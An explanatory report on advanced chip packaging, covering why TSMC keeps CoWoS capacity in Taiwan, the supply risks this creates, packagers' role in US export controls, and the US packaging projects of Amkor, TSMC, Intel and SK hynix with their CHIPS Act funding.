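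TSMC plans to build about 70% of its new plants for advanced chipmaking and packaging in Taiwan. On the October 2026 earnings call, C.C. Wei said the company would build 13 there over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to the transcript in 张. These figures don't show how much of the new packaging capacity will be in Taiwan, because Wei didn't separate the two kinds of plant or give their sizes.

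### Why the work stays in Taiwan

TSMC packages chips near where it makes them. More than 90% of its total capacity was in Taiwan in late 2025, Tung reports, and the share is higher for its most advanced processes. When a finished package fails, engineers have to find out whether the fault is in the die, the interposer or the assembly. This is easier if the people responsible for each are an hour apart and work for the same company.

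Many of TSMC's suppliers are also in Taiwan. Many are small firms that grew up around the company, and Konrad Young, a former TSMC executive, argues in Domino Theory that they would find it harder than TSMC to move to the United States. The pace of AI chip design is also making suppliers and chip companies work more closely together. Eric Lin, general manager of the cooling supplier Jentech, said at a Taipei trade show in September 2026 that companies now have to share their roadmaps and develop products jointly from an early stage. According to SEMI, TSMC and ASE formalised some of this cooperation in 2025 by setting up an alliance with 37 companies to agree on standards.

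Young considers the shortage of engineers TSMC's biggest problem in Arizona. He also blames culture, saying that American engineers keep questioning instructions, while a foundry needs people who carry them out. That is one executive's impression, but the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also names Taiwan's large pool of skilled and fairly cheap labour as a main advantage. It thinks the United States could develop similar strengths, though probably only over decades.

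*Where the U.S.'s Chip Strategy Is Still Falling Short* (Shih and Lin, 2026) attributes Asia's dominance of chip testing and packaging to lower costs, supplier clusters and available workers. Low wages are a good reason to package ordinary chips in Vietnam or Malaysia, but they don't explain why CoWoS is in Taiwan, where wages are higher. TSMC's finance chief said in October that new overseas fabs would lower the company's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the following years. TSMC can afford that with a gross margin of about 66%, so finding suppliers and engineers is probably the bigger obstacle to expanding abroad.

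### From Arizona to Taiwan and back

In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC announced the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. The wafers still have to fly to Taiwan, where TSMC packages the dies with HBM. Finished GPUs bound for American data centres then cross the Pacific again.

*NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that when TSMC made its first GB300 chips in Arizona in July 2026, they still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Some Nvidia products, such as the RTX Pro 6000 workstation card, don't use CoWoS and can avoid the trip. American packaging plants should eventually shorten the route for others. But CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, expects most wafers made in the United States to keep depending on Taiwan, because TSMC is putting most of its future packaging capacity there.

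Air freight adds little to the price of such valuable goods, but the Arizona fabs don't provide an independent supply of AI chips. If packaging in Taiwan stopped, TSMC could keep making dies in Arizona and store them, but other companies could not quickly package them. TSMC doesn't fully disclose its process to the OSATs, which have developed their own processes, so a customer would have to adapt its package to one of those and test it again.

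### Earthquakes, power and blockade

Earthquakes are the most familiar of these risks, and so far TSMC has recovered from them quickly. In January 2025 a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck Chiayi County, where the company was building AP7. TSMC scrapped some wafers and estimated its losses at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, about 0.6% of that quarter's revenue. A stronger earthquake near Chiayi or Tainan could do far more damage, and the expansion is putting more of the world's CoWoS capacity in that area. Plants farther north would probably keep running.

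A power failure could affect all of Taiwan's packaging plants. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and generates over 40% of its electricity from natural gas, which arrives by ship. In 2025 the government required importers to hold only 11 days' supply, so a blockade could shut packaging lines even if the plants were undamaged. Taiwan would not lose all its power as soon as the gas ran out, because coal stocks last longer, and officials could ration power in favour of chip plants.

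A blockade would cut Taiwan's packaging lines off from HBM and Arizona wafers, and finished chips could not leave. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that a blockade that destroyed Taiwan's chip capacity would be an "economic apocalypse", according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*, a repost of a New York Times article. Bessent put Taiwan's share of high-end chip production at 97%, which the newspaper called a slight overstatement. Reliance on Taiwan for packaging adds to the exposure because it extends to chips that TSMC makes in the United States.

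### Packaging companies and export controls

Packaging companies also help the US government enforce its limits on AI chip exports to China, because they know how many dies a customer is joining in one package and whether there is HBM next to them. A foundry can count the transistors on a die, but it may not know how the die will be packaged.

The US Commerce Department used this in a rule published in the Federal Register on January 16, 2025, a few months after TSMC-made dies were found in Huawei's AI processors. Foundries must presume that a logic die made with a 16/14 nm or finer process is meant for a restricted AI chip. One way to overcome the presumption is to have the die packaged by the foundry outside China, or by an OSAT on an approved list, and have that company confirm that the whole package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. For packages without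 HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. ASE and Amkor were both on the original list.

In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate and much broader set of chip export controls published the same week as the packaging provisions. The announcement left those provisions in force.

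## Efforts to build advanced packaging in the United States

Intel packages chips in volume in New Mexico, but no American plant yet does the work that TSMC's CoWoS lines do in Taiwan. Amkor plans to start production in Arizona in early 2028, and TSMC plans to follow before 2029. SK hynix plans to start packaging HBM in Indiana in the second half of 2028. Even if Amkor is on time, TSMC's first Arizona fab will have been making chips for about three years before a high-volume packaging plant opens nearby.

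### Amkor in Peoria

Amkor, the largest OSAT based in the United States, announced its plant in Peoria, near Phoenix, in November 2023. Since then the planned investment has grown sixfold, and the start of production has slipped by at least a year.

| Date | Planned investment | Size | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $2 billion | – | In two to three years |
| December 2024 (CHIPS Act award) | $1.7 billion | 14,500 wafers per month | End of 2027 |
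| August 2025 | $2 billion | Site enlarged from 56 to 104 acres | Early 2028 |
| October 2025 | $7 billion, in two phases | About 70,000 m² of cleanroom | Early 2028 |
| September 2026 | $12 billion, in two phases | About 93,000 m² of cleanroom | Phase 2 building complete by end of 2029 |

The second row is from *Amkor Technology, Inc. (Arizona)*, a project page by NIST, the Commerce Department agency that administers the CHIPS Act. Amkor moved to the larger site through a land swap with the city and broke ground there two months later. Manufacturing Dive reported at the time that Apple would be the plant's first and largest customer and that Nvidia would also use it.

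In September, Amkor (2026) said phase 2 would add 60,000 square metres of cleanroom, the dust-free space where production takes place, to the 33,000 in phase 1. Some of that space was already in the $7 billion plan of 2025, which also had two phases. If phase 1 has not changed, the earlier plan left about 37,000 square metres for phase 2, so the expansion adds about 23,000 square metres for another $5 billion. That is more than twice the earlier cost per square metre. Equipment prices have risen, as TSMC's C.C. Wei noted in July, and Amkor may also have chosen more expensive production lines.

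The number of wafers the plant will process is less certain. *Amkor Unveils $7B Arizona Packaging Campus With 25k Wafers/Month Capacity*, an unsigned summary on an investor site, gives 25,000 per month for phase 1. That figure is unconfirmed, because Amkor's announcements of August 2025 and September 2026 give no wafer count. The only official number is NIST's 14,500, which dates from the smaller plan.

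NIST also expected the plant to process 3.7 million units per month, which suggests that much of its work will not be on AI accelerators. Dividing by the number of wafers gives about 255 units per wafer, each less than 280 square millimetres, while a wafer holds at most about 26 packages the size of Nvidia's B200. Some units may only be tested at the plant, but the number fits phone and computer processors far better than large GPUs, and Apple is the main customer. The plant will still have the 2.5D packaging that AI chips need, in which chips sit side by side on an interposer.

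TSMC and Amkor agreed in October 2024 to bring TSMC's CoWoS and InFO methods to Peoria, Arizona. Using these methods should spare customers much of the redesign and retesting that moving to an OSAT normally requires. In June 2026 the two companies signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging capacity in Arizona together, according to *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026). The ten-year term makes it easier for Amkor to justify a plant that will take years to pay for itself.

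### TSMC in Phoenix

TSMC added packaging to its Arizona plans in March 2025, when it raised its planned investment there from $65 billion to $165 billion. The larger plan has six wafer fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to TSMC.

At first, advanced packaging at TSMC's US site seemed years away. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground on U.S. Advanced Packaging Plants in 2028*, from July 2025, relayed a report by the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ that TSMC would begin with SoIC, which stacks dies directly on top of one another, rather than CoWoS. SoIC alone would not have helped much with AI accelerators, which still need an interposer or bridges to connect to their HBM.

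A month later, MoneyDJ reported a faster schedule, with construction starting in the second half of 2026 and production by 2028. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025), the first plant would handle SoIC and the chip-on-wafer stage of CoWoS, and the second would use CoPoS, the panel-based successor to CoWoS.

In January 2026, TSMC was applying for a permit for its first US packaging plant (Focus Taiwan, 2026). In April, a spokesperson confirmed that early construction had started (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026). The same week, Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, told Reuters that TSMC aimed to have CoWoS and die stacking in Arizona "before 2029" (Nellis and Cherney).

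Zhang's goal still provides the best available date for packaging. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, it did not specify in its announcement which packaging lines would handle which chips, or when, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives a date of the third quarter of 2027, but this is for 3 nm wafers from the second fab, not for packaging.

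If TSMC needs until the end of 2028, the first packaging plant will have taken more than two and a half years from the start of construction. TSMC has been somewhat faster in Taiwan. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025), it broke ground at Chiayi in May 2024 and expected production from one building there in 2026, though archaeological remains delayed the building next to it.

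In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment by another $100 billion, to $265 billion. Wei said this would probably pay for four or more additional plants, and agreed with an analyst that the number included both wafer fabs and packaging. NIST (2026) puts the new total at 12 plants, which matches the eight already planned plus four. Neither Wei nor NIST gave a separate number for packaging, and Wei told investors there was no firm schedule because construction would depend on the market and customers.

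After Wei spoke of another $100 billion at the December ceremony, President Trump put TSMC's total commitment at $365 billion, and a White House official repeated that figure. TSMC told Reuters that Wei had meant the July commitment and that the total was still $265 billion (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*).

### Intel in New Mexico and SK hynix in Indiana

Intel opened Fab 9, its newest packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, in January 2024, as part of a $3.5 billion investment in the site. The site handles both EMIB and Foveros, Intel's die-stacking method. Intel built its packaging business mainly for its own processors. In 2021 it named Amazon's cloud division as its first outside customer. The largest potential order is from Google, which analysts expect to use EMIB-T for a future TPU.

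An EMIB order would not necessarily go to New Mexico, because Intel also has packaging capacity in Malaysia and a partnership with Amkor in South Korea. But Rio Rancho is the only one of these American projects with a working factory, so it could relieve TSMC's customers sooner than a new plant in Arizona.

Packaging could also help Intel win orders for processor wafers, because a customer that already trusts Intel with its packages has less reason to avoid its wafers. When an analyst raised this in July, Wei replied that the two businesses were separate, because otherwise ASE would also compete with TSMC for wafers. The comparison is weak because ASE, unlike Intel, has no advanced wafer fabs.

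In April 2024, SK hynix announced a $3.87 billion plant next to Purdue University in West Lafayette, Indiana. It plans to start stacking and packaging HBM there in the second half of 2028. Unlike the Arizona projects, the plant will produce one of the parts that Amkor and TSMC need for an AI accelerator. Nvidia is SK hynix's main HBM customer, but the stacks could go to any company that packages accelerators, including TSMC in Taiwan.

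### CHIPS Act money for packaging

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research, and both fund packaging. The incentives go to companies that build particular factories. The National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program (NAPMP) pays for research and pilot production, and the Commerce Department originally planned to spend about $3 billion on it.

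| Recipient and project | Type | First announced | Final award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Peoria plant | Incentive | Up to $400 million, July 2024 | Up to $407 million, December 2024 |
| SK hynix, Indiana plant | Incentive | Up to $450 million, August 2024 | Up to $458 million, December 2024 |
| Intel, New Mexico packaging | Incentive | Part of up to $8.5 billion, March 2024 | Up to $500 million of a $7.86 billion award, November 2024 |
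| Absolics, glass substrate plant in Georgia | Incentive | Up to $75 million, May 2024 | Up to $75 million, December 2024 |
| Samsung, packaging plant in Texas | Incentive | Part of up to $6.4 billion, April 2024 | Packaging dropped, December 2024 |
| Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University, substrate research | NAPMP | Up to $300 million, November 2024 | $300 million, January 2025 |
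| Natcast, pilot packaging line in Arizona | NAPMP | – | $1.1 billion, January 2025; withdrawn in August 2025 |

The four factory awards for packaging add up to about $1.4 billion, less than 4% of the manufacturing budget. SK hynix can also borrow up to $500 million from the government. TSMC's $6.6 billion award was for its first three Arizona wafer fabs, so it did not pay for packaging.

An award is the maximum amount a company can receive. The Commerce Department normally pays it in instalments as the company reaches construction and production milestones, so a company that has only started building has received little of the money.

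The Trump administration changed two of these awards in August 2025. It converted Intel's unpaid grants into a purchase of shares, which gave the government a stake of about 10%. Intel received about $5.7 billion of CHIPS money sooner than planned. The revised agreement also removed Intel's project milestones, so the $500 million for New Mexico no longer depends on progress there.

In the other change, which hurt research more, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that the Biden administration had chosen to run national chip research centres. He called that arrangement unlawful. The money included funding for the pilot packaging line, due to open in 2028, where companies were meant to test new packaging methods before committing a factory to them. Losing the line doesn't delay Amkor or TSMC, which are bringing methods that already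 work in Asia, but it makes it harder for smaller American firms to develop their own.

### Comparing American capacity with TSMC's

Amkor's phase 1 will equal about a tenth of TSMC's capacity if Amkor reaches 25,000 wafers per month in 2028 and TSMC reaches the 260,000 that the trade press forecasts for the end of that year. If Amkor instead reaches NIST's figure of 14,500, phase 1 would equal less than 6%.

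Both percentages are probably too high for AI chips. TSMC's figure counts interposer wafers for CoWoS. Amkor's may also include wafers that it only tests or fits with solder bumps, and wafers for phone chips, which use simpler packages. Amkor does not plan to start production until early 2028, and a new plant usually takes many months to reach full output. TSMC's Arizona lines will add to the American total, but their planned capacity is not public.

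A more useful comparison may be with the processor wafers that TSMC makes in Arizona. An interposer for a package like the B200 has about 1.6 times the area of the two processor dies on it, so 25,000 interposer wafers could serve about 16,000 processor wafers per month if every die worked. In practice they could serve more, because some dies on each wafer are faulty. TSMC expects to make tens of thousands of wafers per month in Arizona, though many will be for phones and other products that don't need interposers. If Amkor used all of phase 1 for AI chips, it could package a large share of Arizona's AI dies but would still have a small part of the world's capacity.

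### Subsidies, customers and tariffs

Amkor's first plan is the best evidence that subsidies mattered. The CHIPS grant would have covered 24% of the expected $1.7 billion in capital spending, and a federal tax credit would have covered part of the rest. Amkor is much less able than TSMC to absorb higher American costs. According to the investor-site summary, it is aiming for a gross margin in the mid-to-high teens, compared with about 66% at TSMC. Before the CHIPS Act, no OSAT had built a high-volume advanced packaging plant in the United States.

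Amkor's later expansion is harder to credit to the grant, which stayed at $407 million as the plan grew to $12 billion and now covers only about 3% of it. The tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in July 2025, three months before Amkor announced the $7 billion plan, is much larger. It would be worth up to $2.45 billion on that plan. Adding the grant brings the total close to the $2.8 billion in government support reported in the summary, so public money could still cover about 40% of the $7 billion.

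Phase 2 may not qualify for the credit, which, as amended in 2025, is for construction that begins by the end of 2026. Amkor plans to start phase 2 in late 2027, but it might qualify as part of the existing project, or Congress might extend the deadline. Amkor, however, said it was expanding because customer commitments had already exceeded the capacity of phase 1. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because CoWoS is in short supply and Apple and Nvidia both want American production.

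TSMC's Wei said the July investment was to support demand from "leading U.S. customers" (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department presented it as a result of the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. The deal lets Taiwanese companies that build chip plants in the United States import a certain quantity of chips without paying the new semiconductor tariffs. This gives TSMC a reason to build there even if packaging in Taiwan is cheaper.

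Both explanations serve the interests of the people giving them, and they overlap because the threat of tariffs also leads American customers to ask for domestic supply. At the December ceremony, Wei joked that meeting supporters always meant adding another $100 billion. Political pressure probably affected the size and timing of TSMC's announcements more than its decision to build packaging plants, since its Arizona fabs were already sending dies to Taiwan, where its packaging lines were full. Subsidies probably mattered most to Amkor at the start, with customer demand becoming more important as the plan grew.

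### What would still come from abroad

A package assembled in Arizona will still depend on Asian parts. Japanese and Taiwanese companies, such as Ibiden and Unimicron, make most of the large substrates for AI chips, and Japan's Ajinomoto supplies nearly all the insulating film inside them. Absolics hopes to replace the substrate's resin core with glass, which bends less, but its Georgia plant is small and customers still have to approve the product.

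Most HBM will also keep coming from South Korea. SK hynix's Indiana plant will assemble stacks from memory dies that the company still makes in South Korea. Micron, the main American memory maker, said in June 2025 that it would also bring HBM packaging to the United States. It plans to make more of its memory dies there too, so it could eventually offer HBM stacks made and packaged entirely in the country.

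The factories will also need foreign equipment. Besi in the Netherlands makes machines that place dies with great precision, and Disco in Japan dominates the market for wafer grinders and saws. American companies such as Applied Materials and KLA supply other important tools, so the United States is in a better position on equipment than on substrates. A finished plant can also run for some time without new machines, whereas it uses up substrates and HBM every day.

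Experienced staff may be the hardest of these to import in large numbers. Amkor expects to employ more than 3,500 people in Arizona once both phases are running. It will compete for workers with TSMC, which expects to employ more than 18,000 at its Arizona campus. In 2023 TSMC had to send workers from Taiwan to help set up its first Arizona fab. The CHIPS award to Amkor includes $7 million for training, or about $3,500 for each of the 2,000 manufacturing jobs planned at the time.
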